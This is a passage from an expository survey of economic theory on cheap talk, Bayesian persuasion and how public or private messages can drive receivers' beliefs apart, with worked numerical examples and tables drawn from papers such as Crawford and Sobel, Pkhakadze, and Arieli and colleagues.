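One example, which goes back to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, is a seller with several products who doesn't mind which one he sells. Suppose he has nine, and each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the buyer. If he names the best one, she expects it to be worth 0.9 and each of the others 0.45. He has no reason to name a different product, because she would expect that one to be worth 0.9 too. If her alternative to buying is also equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, she buys 90% of the time, compared with 50% if he says nothing. He could do no better by committing in advance to a rule for what to tell her.

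Their broker, by contrast, cannot produce extreme estimates, because his fee is proportional to the size of the trade. Suppose a client's ideal holding of an asset is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and she now holds 0.5. If one message moved her estimate further from 0.5 than another, it would lead to a larger trade, so the broker would always send it. His messages must therefore all move her estimate equally far from 0.5.

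The best the broker can do is tell her whether her ideal holding is above or below 0.5, which takes her estimate to 0.75 or 0.25. If the fee is 0.1 per unit, she then moves her holding to 0.65 or 0.35. The variance of her estimate is 0.0625, compared with 0.083 under full disclosure. Lipnowski and Ravid find that the size of the fee doesn't affect what he tells her, so she is always better off with a lower fee.

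### An adviser who always wants a little more

Other senders do care about the state, such as the adviser who wants a minister to spend 0.1 more than a project needs. This time he always knows the amount needed, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, but he has no proof. If she took his figures at face value, he would add 0.1 to each.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show that such a sender can only say which of a few intervals the amount lies in. (The theorem is correct, but the original proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, repaired.) The minister spends the midpoint of the interval he names. If the amount is exactly on the boundary between two intervals, he must be indifferent between naming one and naming the other, so the spending he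 wants must be halfway between their midpoints. Write $t_{i-1}$, $t_i$ and $t_{i+1}$ for three boundaries in a row, and $b$ for the extra spending he wants. Then

$$t_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2} + \frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t_{i+1}-t_i = (t_i - t_{i-1}) + 4b.$$

Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it, or 0.4 here. Two intervals fit, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1, and the minister spends 0.15 or 0.65. Three intervals would not fit, because even if the first had no length, the other two would need 0.4 and 0.8.

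| Extra spending the adviser wants | Most messages he can use | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.080 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.053 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.023 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under full disclosure, the minister's estimates would range from 0 to 1. Talk narrows that range, mostly at the top. Even an adviser who wants just 0.01 more can't convince her that a project needs more than 0.87, though he can convince her that one needs almost nothing. An adviser who wants 0.2 more will say "low" only if the amount is below 0.1, so hearing it lowers her estimate to 0.05, which is lower than an adviser who wants only 0.1 more can ever take it. If the adviser wanted her to spend as much as possible, she would learn nothing from him.

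The table shows the most informative equilibrium in each case, but there are always others with fewer messages, including babbling. Sobel describes a reason, from his work with Chen and Kartik, to expect the most informative one. Suppose the adviser wants the minister to spend 0.1 more than the project needs, and it needs nothing, so he would like her to spend 0.1. If he is babbling, she spends 0.5, and he would rather she knew the truth and spent nothing. With two intervals she spends 0.15, which he prefers to her spending nothing. Chen, Kartik and Sobel argue for equilibria in which an adviser in this position would not rather she knew the truth. In standard cases, only the equilibrium with the most messages meets this condition.

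### When the sender can sometimes rewrite the report

Many institutions are only partly bound to report what they find. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) give the example of a country's leader who wants a firm to invest as much as possible. He publicly commissions a report from the central bank on whether the economy is good or bad. The firm sees the result of the report as designed with some probability, called the bank's credibility. Otherwise, the leader secretly replaces it with a result of his choice.

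The firm's prior that the economy is good is 0.5. It makes a large investment, worth 2 to the leader, if its belief is at least 0.75. It makes no investment if its belief is 0.25 or less, and in between it makes a small one, worth 1. In a good economy a large investment earns the firm 1 and a small one 0.75, and in a bad economy it loses 1 or 0.25. The outcomes that are best for the leader are:

| Credibility | Firm's beliefs | Average investment | Firm's average profit | Variance of belief |
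|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 (50%) or 0.75 (50%) | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 0.7 | 0 (20%), 0.25 (20%) or 0.75 (60%) | 1.4 | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| 2/3 | 0 (33%) or 0.75 (67%) | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| Below 2/3 | 0.5 (always) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

As credibility falls from 0.75 to 2/3, the firm's beliefs become more spread out and its profits rise. Whenever the leader rewrites the report, he makes it "good". To keep "good" convincing enough for the firm to make a large investment, he has to commission a more accurate report, which sometimes leaves the firm certain that the economy is bad.

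At a credibility of 2/3, the report has to be perfectly accurate. Of 600 economies, 300 are good and 300 are bad. All the good ones get a "good" report, as do the 100 bad ones where the leader steps in, so the firm's belief after "good" is exactly 0.75. If he stepped in any more often, even a perfect report couldn't raise the firm's belief to 0.75, and he would do no better than by saying nothing.

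In the prosecutor's case, the collapse occurs without the gradual rise in dispersion. His best investigation already leaves the judge certain of innocence after an "innocent" report, so he can't make that report more informative. The investigation reports "guilty" for three sevenths of innocent defendants, and he wins just as often if he can rewrite reports up to that share of the time. If credibility is at least 4/7, he still wins 60% of cases and leaves the judge's belief in guilt at 0 or 0.5, but just below 4/7 he wins none.

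Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such a collapse happens at some prior and some level of credibility whenever the sender benefits from commitment. But it rarely happens close to full credibility, so theories that assume commitment usually still hold when there is a small risk of tampering.

In *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, Lyu and Suen (2022) study a sender who publicly commits to a test, sees the result in private and then says whatever he likes about it. If he doesn't care about the state, the possible outcomes are the same as under ordinary cheap talk, so choosing the test in public doesn't help.

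A long relationship can do more, even if the adviser never learns whether the client followed his advice. In Jain (2026), *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, the receiver counts the sender's messages. Suppose the adviser with unequal pay gives advice on 300 occasions, and the client allows him 200 "buys" and 100 "sells". She treats any "buy" beyond the 200th as a "sell". He can then choose only when to say "buy", and he has no reason to withhold it before a rise. Her belief is again 0.75 after "buy" and 0 after "sell", but now she follows his advice to buy every time, and he earns the same 0.83 as under commitment.

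This works only if the client sticks to the quota when it goes against her own judgement, which may happen in the last few rounds. Jain's definition of equilibrium allows this because it lets each party pass up small gains. Jain contrasts this with earlier work by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, who require the client to do what is best for her in every round and find that repetition then doesn't help a sender of this kind.

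## How can one public message drive two receivers apart?

A public message can drive two receivers apart only if they already disagree about something, because receivers who share all their beliefs still agree after hearing the same message. The initial disagreement may be about the fact itself or about something that affects how to read the message.

### Disagreeing about the fact itself

Suppose Nora thinks a gearbox is sound with probability 0.5, and Omar thinks so with probability 0.1. Both read a report from a garage they know is right 80% of the time. A pass multiplies each person's odds by 4 and a fail divides them by 4, so their beliefs always move in the same direction, but the gap between them can widen. A pass takes Nora to 0.8 and Omar only to 0.31, so the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.49. A fail takes them to 0.2 and 0.03, and the gap shrinks to 0.17.

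Neither Nora nor Omar expects the gap to widen on average. Nora thinks a pass and a fail are equally likely, so she expects a gap of 0.33. Omar thinks the gearbox will probably fail, and he expects a gap of 0.26. Kartik, Lee and Suen prove in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (2019) that when there are two states, each person expects a more informative signal to bring the other's belief closer to his or her own prior. The paper was published as *Information Validates the Prior* (2021).

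| Garage's accuracy | Nora expects Omar to end up at | Omar expects Nora to end up at | Gap Nora expects | Gap Omar expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The proof uses the fact that Nora's odds are always nine times Omar's, whatever the report. If her posterior is $\mu$, his must be

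$$\frac{\mu}{9 - 8\mu},$$

which curves upwards as $\mu$ rises. From Nora's point of view, her own posterior averages 0.5 under any signal, and a more informative signal spreads it out more. Spreading out the input of an upward-curving function raises its average output, so the better the garage, the higher she expects Omar to end up. The function that gives her posterior in terms of his curves downwards, so he expects a better garage to bring her lower.

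The theorem covers what Nora and Omar expect, and therefore also the expectations of anyone whose probability lies between theirs. But the seller may know that the gearbox is sound. He then expects a pass 80% of the time and an average gap of 0.43, so he could order this inspection expecting it to drive them apart. This wouldn't work for long, because enough inspections would convince both that the gearbox is sound.

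People who began with the same prior can also disagree if one of them learns something and hides it. Suppose the seller has a record that puts the probability of a sound gearbox at 0.2, and his silence has left a buyer believing it is 0.4. If she then has a garage inspect the car, he expects her belief to fall to 0.33 on average. Kartik and colleagues use this reasoning to study how a sender's disclosure changes when the receiver has other sources of information.

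With more than two states, the theorem needs two more conditions. First, for every pair of states, the same receiver's prior must give higher odds than the other's to the higher state relative to the lower one. Second, it must be possible to rank the signal's messages so that a higher message always favours higher states over lower ones.

A message that rules out the middle outcome violates the second condition. Suppose a new tax will lower rents by 1%, leave them unchanged or raise them by 1%. Nora gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, and Omar gives them 0.01, 0.20 and 0.79. Nora expects a fall of 0.88%, and Omar expects a rise of 0.78%. If they both learn only that rents will change, she expects a fall of 0.98% and he expects a rise of 0.98%. Before they learned whether rents would change, Nora would have expected Omar's estimate to move away from hers, to an average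 rise of 0.88%.

In *Bayesian Polarization*, however, Danenberg (2026) describes a theorem by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff that limits how far apart two receivers can move. When a single question has finitely many ordered answers, no public message can shift one person's whole distribution down and the other's whole distribution up. In the rent example, Nora's probability of a rise goes up slightly, from 0.010 to 0.011, and Omar's probability of a fall goes up from 0.010 to 0.013.

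The condition on the priors matters too, even when the signal is well behaved. It isn't enough for one person to assign a higher probability than the other does to the state exceeding any given level. Kartik and colleagues give an example where this holds, and one person's estimate is 3.33 while the other's is 2.67. The first expects the second's estimate to average 3.56 after the signal, which is above her own 3.33.

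### Disagreeing about whom to trust

Now suppose that Nora and Omar both put the probability that the gearbox is sound at 0.5. Two garages, A and B, have inspected it. One of them is always right and the other guesses at random. Nora puts the probability that A is the reliable one at 0.3, and Omar puts it at 0.8.

The seller publishes both reports. If the garages agree, Nora and Omar both learn the truth, because one of them is always right. But if A passes the gearbox and B fails it, the gearbox is sound exactly when A is the good garage. Nora's probability that it is sound then drops to 0.3, and Omar's rises to 0.8. If A fails it and B passes it, hers rises to 0.7 and his drops to 0.2.

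The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that both people agree on how likely each message is in each state of the gearbox. Nora thinks a pass from A and a fail from B are more than twice as likely if the gearbox is worn, while Omar thinks they are four times as likely if it is sound.

Researchers had found this route to divergence before anyone studied a sender who controls the message. According to Danenberg, Andreoni and Mylovanov gave a simple example and experimental evidence, and Jern, Chang and Kemp built further examples from networks of linked beliefs. Benoît and Dubra worked out which public messages can drive people apart on one yes-or-no question when a second such question is in the background. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz showed that disagreement can persist even after infinitely many signals if people are unsure how to interpret them.

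Suppose two people read the same climate studies, and one suspects climate scientists of exaggerating the human contribution to climate change while the other suspects them of playing it down. Both can follow Bayes' rule and end up further apart. Pkhakadze gives this example in *Polarizing Cheap Talk*, which asks whether a sender would ever exploit such a disagreement.

### An adviser with two listeners

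Pkhakadze starts from the adviser who always wants a little more spending and cannot prove what he says, and adds a second listener. Suppose Nora and Omar each run a region and must decide how much to spend on the same kind of project. The amount needed is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each of them wants to spend that amount. The adviser knows the amount needed and wants their average spending to be 0.1 above it. Nora and Omar both hear everything he says.

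He also knows which of two consultancies, A and B, is reliable. Nora thinks it is A with probability 0.3, and Omar thinks so with probability 0.8. The adviser uses two messages, exactly one of which is always true:

- "If A is reliable, the project needs less than 0.8. If B is, it needs at least 0.7."
- "If A is reliable, the project needs at least 0.8. If B is, it needs less than 0.7."

When Nora hears the first message, she considers two possibilities. One is that A is reliable and the amount is below 0.8, which has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and an average amount of 0.4. The other is that B is reliable and the amount is at least 0.7, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and an average of 0.85. Her estimate is therefore

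$$\frac{0.24 \times 0.4 + 0.21 \times 0.85}{0.24 + 0.21} = 0.61.$$

The same calculation for Omar gives 0.44.

| Message | Nora's estimate | Omar's estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.524 |
| Second | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.527 |

If the adviser used 0.692 instead of 0.7, the two averages would both be 0.525. He cares only about average spending, so he would have no reason to send the false message, and Nora and Omar would have no reason to doubt the true one.

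Average spending is 0.525 after either message, although it would be 0.5 if he said nothing. This would be impossible if Nora and Omar agreed about the consultancies, because their estimates would have to average 0.5 across the two messages. Each person's estimate still averages 0.5 when weighted by how likely that person thinks each message is, but they disagree about those probabilities. Nora thinks the second message, which lowers her estimate, is more likely, while Omar thinks the first, which lowers his, is more likely. Each person's estimate moves less after the message they consider more likely. So after either message, one person's estimate rises by more than the other's falls.

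The adviser wants Nora and Omar to spend more, and their disagreement is a by-product. His average loss, the squared distance between their spending and the spending he wants, falls from 0.093 to 0.089.

He can combine this with ordinary cheap talk. When the reliability beliefs are 1/3 and 2/3, he first tells them whether the amount is above or below about 0.31, and then links the rest of his message to the consultancies. They spend 0.16 or 0.66 on average, compared with 0.15 or 0.65 under ordinary cheap talk.

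The more Nora and Omar disagree about the consultancies, the more the adviser can do:

| Probability that A is reliable (Nora, Omar) | Average spending he can bring about without narrowing the range first | Estimates if he splits the range at 0.5 | Extra spending at which he can no longer separate low amounts from high ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.26 |
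| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.29 |
| 0, 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.375 |

The last column gives half the highest average in the second column. At that point, the interval for low amounts has zero length, and an adviser who knows that the project needs nothing is indifferent between average spending of zero and the highest average he can bring about. But even an adviser who wants far more than this can shift average spending within the range in the second column.

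Pkhakadze also argues that every equilibrium either is ordinary cheap talk or gives the sender the same payoffs as one in which the receivers' beliefs move apart. If that is right, an adviser who could choose the equilibrium would never do worse by choosing one that moves his listeners' beliefs apart. But the paper is an unpublished draft, and it marks the proof of one lemma behind this claim as forthcoming. The examples don't depend on the lemma, and anyone can check them by hand.

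### How far apart a public message can push people

In *Polarizing persuasion*, Anderson and Pkhakadze (2025) work out which combinations of beliefs a sender can produce by committing to a signal. Their model has two yes-or-no facts. The receivers share a prior about the fact that matters to them but have different priors about the other.

The garages illustrate the main limit. Omar's probability that A is the good garage is 2.67 times Nora's (0.8 against 0.3), and his probability that B is the good one is 0.29 times hers (0.2 against 0.7). If the gearbox is sound, Omar's probability of getting any given message must therefore be between 0.29 and 2.67 times Nora's, and the same is true if the gearbox is worn. Each person's odds after the message depend on the ratio of their probabilities of getting it in these two cases. So Omar's odds that the gearbox is sound can be at most 2.67/0.29, or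 about 9.3, times Nora's.

A public message can carry a disagreement over from one question to another, but two people's odds on the new question can't differ by a larger factor than their odds on the old one did. Conflicting reports from the garages reach this limit, leaving Omar's odds at 4 to 1 and Nora's at 3 to 7. To leave one of them at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the odds would have to differ by a factor of 81, which is possible only if their odds about the garages already differ by at least that much.

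Anderson and Pkhakadze also solve for the largest gap the sender can expect to create. If the gearbox is equally likely to be sound or worn, and its condition is unrelated to which garage is good, this gap equals the difference between the receivers' beliefs about the garages, which is 0.5 here. Publishing both reports creates half that gap on average, because the garages agree half the time. To create the full gap, the seller would have to announce only whether this statement is true: "The gearbox is sound and A is good, or it is worn and B is good." If Nora were certain that one garage is good and Omar were certain that the other is, this announcement would always leave one of them certain that the gearbox is sound and the other certain that it is worn.

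They prove that the sender's payoff never falls when the receivers' prior disagreement grows. Suppose the seller thinks either garage is equally likely to be the good one, while Nora's and Omar's probabilities that it is A move from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.1 and 0.9. He can still produce any reactions he could before by basing his messages on a clue that identifies the good garage 75% of the time, instead of on the truth. Nora thinks the clue points to A with probability 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.3, and Omar thinks it does with probability 0.7, so they react to messages about the clue just as they used to react to messages about the garages.

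A sender who wants to persuade both receivers usually won't aim for the largest possible gap. An earlier version, *Polarizing Persuasion* (2023), considers receivers whose priors about the second fact disagree extremely and a sender who wants both to hold a high belief. For two broad classes of payoffs, the sender's best signal creates an expected gap equal to the prior probability of the state he likes least.

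Suppose the gearbox is sound with probability 0.3, Nora is certain that B is the good garage, Omar is certain that it is A, and the seller gains equally from any rise in either person's belief that the gearbox is sound. If it is sound, he nearly always says so, and both believe him. If it is worn and B is the good garage, he announces "sound and A is good, or worn and B is good". This true statement leaves Omar certain that the gearbox is sound and Nora certain that it is worn. If it is worn and A is the good garage, he announces "sound and B is good, or worn and A is good", which leaves Nora wrongly certain that it is sound and Omar certain that it is worn. He must also occasionally make these two announcements when the gearbox is sound, because otherwise they could not convince anyone that it is. He therefore convinces both people when the gearbox is sound and one when it is worn, an average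 of 1.3 people, compared with 0.6 under full disclosure. The expected gap between their beliefs is about 0.7. Pkhakadze describes the same pattern for convex payoffs, with three messages, two of which leave the receivers with opposite beliefs.

The seller can do this because he thinks at least one of his listeners is wrong about how often each message arises. The same disagreement occurs when a sender and a single receiver have different priors, a case *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) analyses. Under the sender's probabilities, the receiver's posterior beliefs then need not average to her prior.

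### Messages that link two questions

In these examples, the second fact matters only as a clue to the first. Danenberg shows that when people care about both questions, one message can drive them apart on both. Suppose Nora and Omar each have views on whether liberal or conservative policy is best for the economy and for immigration. They then learn that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which.

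| Best policies | Nora before | Nora after | Omar before | Omar after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal on both | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conservative on both | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

Before the message, Nora put the probability that the liberal policy is best at 5/8 on each issue, and Omar put it at 3/8. Afterwards, Nora put it at 3/4 and Omar at 1/4, so the gap between them doubled on both issues. The message favours neither side, but it rules out the mixed combinations, which had kept each of them closer to the middle.

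If Nora and Omar had learned instead that the best policy is liberal on one issue and conservative on the other, both would have ended up at 1/2 on each issue, and the gap would have closed. They think the two messages are equally likely, so before hearing either one they expect the gap to average 1/4, its initial size. Danenberg notes that divergence can be made likely, but doing so makes it smaller.

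His main theorem, which sets aside some borderline priors, gives three conditions that evidence must meet to drive two people apart on two issues and keep them apart, however much of it arrives. The evidence must leave the most extreme positions on each issue possible while ruling out some of the combinations that contain them. It must not point to an answer that is liberal overall or conservative overall, and it must not tie higher values on one issue to lower values on the other. With two answers per issue, only the kind of message in the table meets all three conditions. With more answers, other kinds of evidence also meet them, such as evidence that rules out only the two combinations that are extreme on both issues.

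More evidence of the same kind won't lead people to agree, because it can't be used to distinguish "liberal on both" from "conservative on both". But if people know that a garage is right 80% of the time, they will agree after enough of its reports.

The message makes both Nora and Omar think it more likely that the best policies are conservative on both issues, so they move in the same direction on that question. Danenberg proves that no public message can push two people apart on every question of this kind, including questions that combine issues, such as whether at least one of the best policies is conservative.

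Danenberg's model has no sender, but a sender who benefits from controversy would want evidence like this. Danenberg mentions the tobacco industry, which, according to Oreskes and Conway, exploited broadcasters' duty to give balanced coverage to prolong the argument about whether smoking is harmful.

### Do they have to agree to disagree?

Nora and Omar could diverge because they disagreed about the garages or the consultancies and kept disagreeing. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have a common prior, and each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on, their probabilities must be equal. Pkhakadze avoids this result by assuming that the receivers have different priors about the consultancies and that neither treats the other's view as evidence.

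Suppose instead that Nora and Omar both started at 0.5, and then each saw separate evidence that moved her to 0.3 and him to 0.8. If they share what they learned, they can multiply the odds, 3/7 × 4 = 12/7, and both end up at 0.63. The adviser's first message would now lead both to estimate 0.48, and his second 0.53. They no longer diverge, and the adviser also loses his credibility, because he wants more spending and would always send the second message. He could adjust the boundaries until both messages led to the same average spending again. But when two people share all their beliefs, two messages that lead to the same estimate can only lead to the estimate they started with, 0.5.

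With a common prior, a public message can drive people apart only while they know little about each other. Pkhakadze points out that the equilibrium still holds if neither receiver knows the other's view and each reacts only to the message. But it stops holding once Nora and Omar see each other's decisions, because each can then infer the other's evidence. When Omar sees Nora spend 0.61, for example, he can work out that her evidence pointed to B.

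The assumption of open disagreement is more reasonable in some cases than in others. Two officials who can look up the consultancies' track records have little reason to stay at 0.3 and 0.8. But people who distrust a newspaper usually know that millions of others trust it, and this rarely changes their minds. In a 2025 Pew survey that Danenberg cites, 67% of Americans said that partisans disagree about basic facts mainly because they interpret the same information differently. This is only public opinion about the cause, but it fits the mechanism in these models better than the idea that each side never sees the other's evidence.

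If the disagreement is about whom to trust, more evidence about the disputed fact may not bring people together, but evidence about the sources should. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia similarly argue that people must first share the background assumptions they use to weigh evidence. In 3,051 debates on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, they find that concession and empathy predicted changes of mind, while direct challenges predicted the opposite. That fits their argument, but we would see much the same pattern if people simply gave way more easily to someone polite.

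## How far apart can private messages drive two receivers?

Suppose Nora and Omar now both think the gearbox is sound with probability 0.5, and both trust the same garages. Because they agree, no public message can make their beliefs diverge, so the seller speaks to each of them privately. He commits to a rule that they both know, but neither hears what he says to the other.

The widest possible split would put one of them at 1 and the other at 0 every time, with Nora at 1 half the time. Each person's beliefs would average to 0.5, so the seller could produce either person's beliefs separately. But he can't produce both together, because whenever one of them was certain the gearbox was sound, the other would be certain it was worn, and it can't be both.

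Aumann's agreement theorem applies here again, because each receiver could work out the other's belief from their own. It also rules out a milder split in which one receiver's belief is 0.6 whenever the other's is 0.4.

### Which pairs of beliefs are possible

In 1995, Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera found a condition that covers every case with two receivers and two states. Arieli and colleagues show that it amounts to a version of Aumann's theorem for two people who each know only roughly what the other believes.

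Write $x$ for Nora's belief and $y$ for Omar's. Take any set $A$ of beliefs that she might hold and any set $B$ that he might hold. Then

$$P(x\in A,\ y\notin B)\ \ge\ E[x\cdot 1_{x\in A}] - E[y\cdot 1_{y\in B}],$$

where $1_{x\in A}$ equals 1 when her belief is in $A$ and 0 otherwise. The same must hold with Nora and Omar swapped.

To see why, imagine a coupon that pays 1 if the gearbox is sound. Omar owns one, and so does a dealer who knows what both people believe. The dealer sells a coupon to Nora whenever her belief is in $A$ and buys Omar's whenever his belief is in $B$, each time at a price equal to that person's belief. That price is what the coupon is worth on average given what the person knows, so Nora and Omar both break even on average, and so does the dealer.

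The right-hand side of the condition is the dealer's average takings. She can lose only when she sells to Nora without buying from Omar, because she must then give up her own coupon, which is worth at most 1. If her average takings exceeded the probability of this, she would make a profit on average, which is impossible. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if no such plan earns the dealer a profit, some rule for private messages produces the beliefs.

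Suppose the seller wants Nora and Omar each to be at 0.9 half the time and at 0.1 the other half. The dealer could sell to Nora when she is at 0.9 and buy from Omar when he is at 0.1, collecting a net 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4 on average. So Nora and Omar must both be at 0.9 at least 40% of the time. They must both be at 0.1 just as often, so they agree at least 80% of the time.

Weaker beliefs leave more room for disagreement. If the beliefs are 2/3 and 1/3, Nora and Omar need to agree only a third of the time. Of 600 cars, 300 have sound gearboxes and 300 have worn ones. For 100 of the sound ones, the seller says "good" to both people, and for 100 of the worn ones, he says "bad" to both. For the remaining 200 of each kind, he says "good" to one person and "bad" to the other, with Nora hearing "good" for 100 and Omar for the other 100. Nora hears "good" 300 times, and 200 of those gearboxes are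 sound, so she believes 2/3. She also knows that Omar has probably heard "bad", since he has in 200 of the 300 cases, but this is already accounted for in her 2/3.

With three receivers, a set of beliefs can be impossible to produce even if every pair meets the condition. The seller can make two people's beliefs that the gearbox is sound independent, with each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. He draws two random numbers in that range that add up to more than 1 if the gearbox is sound and less than 1 if it is worn, and tells each person one of them. He can't do this with three people. Suppose a dealer trades a ticket that pays 1 if the gearbox is sound, buying from anyone whose belief is below 1/3 and selling to anyone whose belief is above 2/3, always at a price equal to that person's belief. After subtracting what he spends on tickets, he would take in 0.67 on average, and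 his average net payout would be at most 0.56. If the beliefs were correct, he would break even on average, so no messages can produce them.

### The largest squared gap

The sender may want to know how large he can make the average squared gap between the two receivers' beliefs. Arieli and colleagues answer this question using geometry.

Let $S$ be 1 if the gearbox is sound and 0 if it is worn. Nora's belief $x$ is her best estimate of $S$. Her error $S - x$ averages zero after every message, so it is uncorrelated with her belief. We can represent $x - p$, $S - x$ and $S - p$ as arrows whose squared lengths are their variances. Uncorrelated quantities are at right angles, so $x - p$ and $S - x$ are perpendicular arrows that add up to $S - p$. This makes Nora's belief a projection of the state.

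The three arrows form a right-angled triangle whose longest side is $S - p$. All right-angled triangles that share a longest side have their third corner on the same sphere, and that side is its diameter. Omar's belief is a projection of the same state, so it lies on the same sphere. The diameter is the standard deviation of the state, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and two points on a sphere are never further apart than its diameter. So

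$$E[(x-y)^2] \le p(1-p).$$

One end of the diameter is the prior and the other is the state. The seller therefore reaches the limit by telling one receiver the truth and the other nothing. He could also toss a coin each time to decide whom to tell. With a prior of 0.5, the receivers' beliefs always differ by 0.5, and the squared difference is 0.25.

This limit equals the maximum variance of one receiver's belief under full disclosure. The seller reaches it by fully informing one receiver and leaving the other at the prior. Neither receiver is misled, and only one of them ever holds an extreme belief.

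*A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2022) extends the result to larger groups. If the number of people is even, the sender maximises the average variance of beliefs across the group by telling half of them everything and the other half nothing. Telling some people everything and the rest nothing is not always best when the number is odd. With three people and a prior of 0.5, it gives a variance of at most 0.056, but telling one person the truth and giving the other two the messages from the 600 cars raises it to 0.058.

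### Beliefs that move in opposite directions

When the seller tells only one receiver the truth, the other's belief doesn't move, so the covariance of their beliefs is zero. To make their beliefs move in opposite directions as much as possible, the seller has to use a different pair of points on the sphere.

Let $R$ be the sphere's radius. Let $e$ be an arrow of length 1 pointing from the prior towards the centre, and let $a$ and $b$ be arrows of length 1 pointing from the centre towards Nora's and Omar's beliefs. The covariance of the beliefs is then

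$$R^2\,(e+a)\cdot(e+b) = R^2\,(1 + e\cdot a + e\cdot b + a\cdot b).$$

The squared length of $e+a+b$ is $3 + 2(e\cdot a + e\cdot b + a\cdot b)$. This can't be negative, so the three dot products add up to at least −3/2, and the covariance is at least $-R^2/2 = -p(1-p)/8$. With a prior of 0.5, this bound is −1/32.

Arieli and colleagues show that four pairs of beliefs reach this limit:

| Nora | Omar | Probability |
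|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

The seller can produce them by giving Nora a report that is right 75% of the time and telling Omar the truth only when her report is wrong. Omar's belief therefore changes only when Nora's has moved in the wrong direction.

A sender who cares most about large gaps might want to maximise the average cubed gap instead. Telling only one person the truth gives 0.125 at a prior of 0.5. Arieli and colleagues give a better scheme. If the gearbox is sound, the seller says "good" to both people. If it is worn, he tells one of them so, chosen at random, and says "good" to the other. A person who hears "good" then believes the gearbox is sound with probability 2/3. Half the time both people are at 2/3, and otherwise one is at 2/3 and the other at 0, so the average cubed gap is 0.148.

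| Scheme, with a prior of 0.5 | Average gap | Average squared gap | Average cubed gap | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person learns the truth, the other nothing | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Omar learns the truth when Nora's report is wrong | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.117 | −0.031 |
| Beliefs of 0 and 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.148 | −0.028 |

The sender's best scheme therefore depends on how he measures the gap. At this prior, telling only one person the truth is best when the gap is squared or raised to any lower power. The scheme with beliefs of 0 and 2/3 does better once the power exceeds about 2.4. According to Arieli and Babichenko, the best scheme for powers above 2 was still unknown when they wrote.

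In all three schemes, the two messages together reveal the gearbox's condition, so Nora's and Omar's beliefs stay apart only as long as they don't share their messages with each other.

### How often can two people disagree radically?

Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions*, ask how often two people with a common prior can hold beliefs at least a given distance apart. If the distance is 0.8, one person's belief must be 0.2 or below and the other's 0.8 or above, so one of them is confident and wrong. Bayesian beliefs are calibrated, so each person is that confident and wrong at most 20% of the time. A gap of at least 0.8 can therefore occur at most 40% of the time.

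The exact limit is a little lower. For a gap of at least $1-\delta$, with $\delta$ below one half, it is

$$\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}.$$

Burdzy and Pitman prove this for the case where each person has only two possible beliefs. They credit the general proof, which they call long and difficult, to Burdzy and Pal's *Contradictory predictions* (2019).

| Gap of at least | Most often it can arise |
|---|---|
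| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 57% |
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 2% |

To reach the limit for 0.8 from a prior of 0.5, the seller first makes a public statement that moves both people to 2/3 or 1/3. If they are at 2/3, he says "good" to both when the gearbox is sound and to only one of them when it is worn. Hearing "good" moves a person to 0.8, and in the third of cases where the gearbox is worn, the other person goes to 0. If they are at 1/3, he does the reverse. The average cubed gap is 0.171, higher than for any scheme in the earlier table.

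The seller needs to keep secrets from both people to do this. If Nora heard everything he told Omar, their beliefs could differ by 0.8 or more at most 20% of the time.

### Outlets that cover different things

Few senders can send each person a separate message under a rule that everyone knows, but people who follow different news outlets also hear different things, even if nobody is trying to divide them. *Media Competition and Social Disagreement* (Perego and Yuksel, 2022) studies outlets that seek only profit and readers who share a prior and reason correctly.

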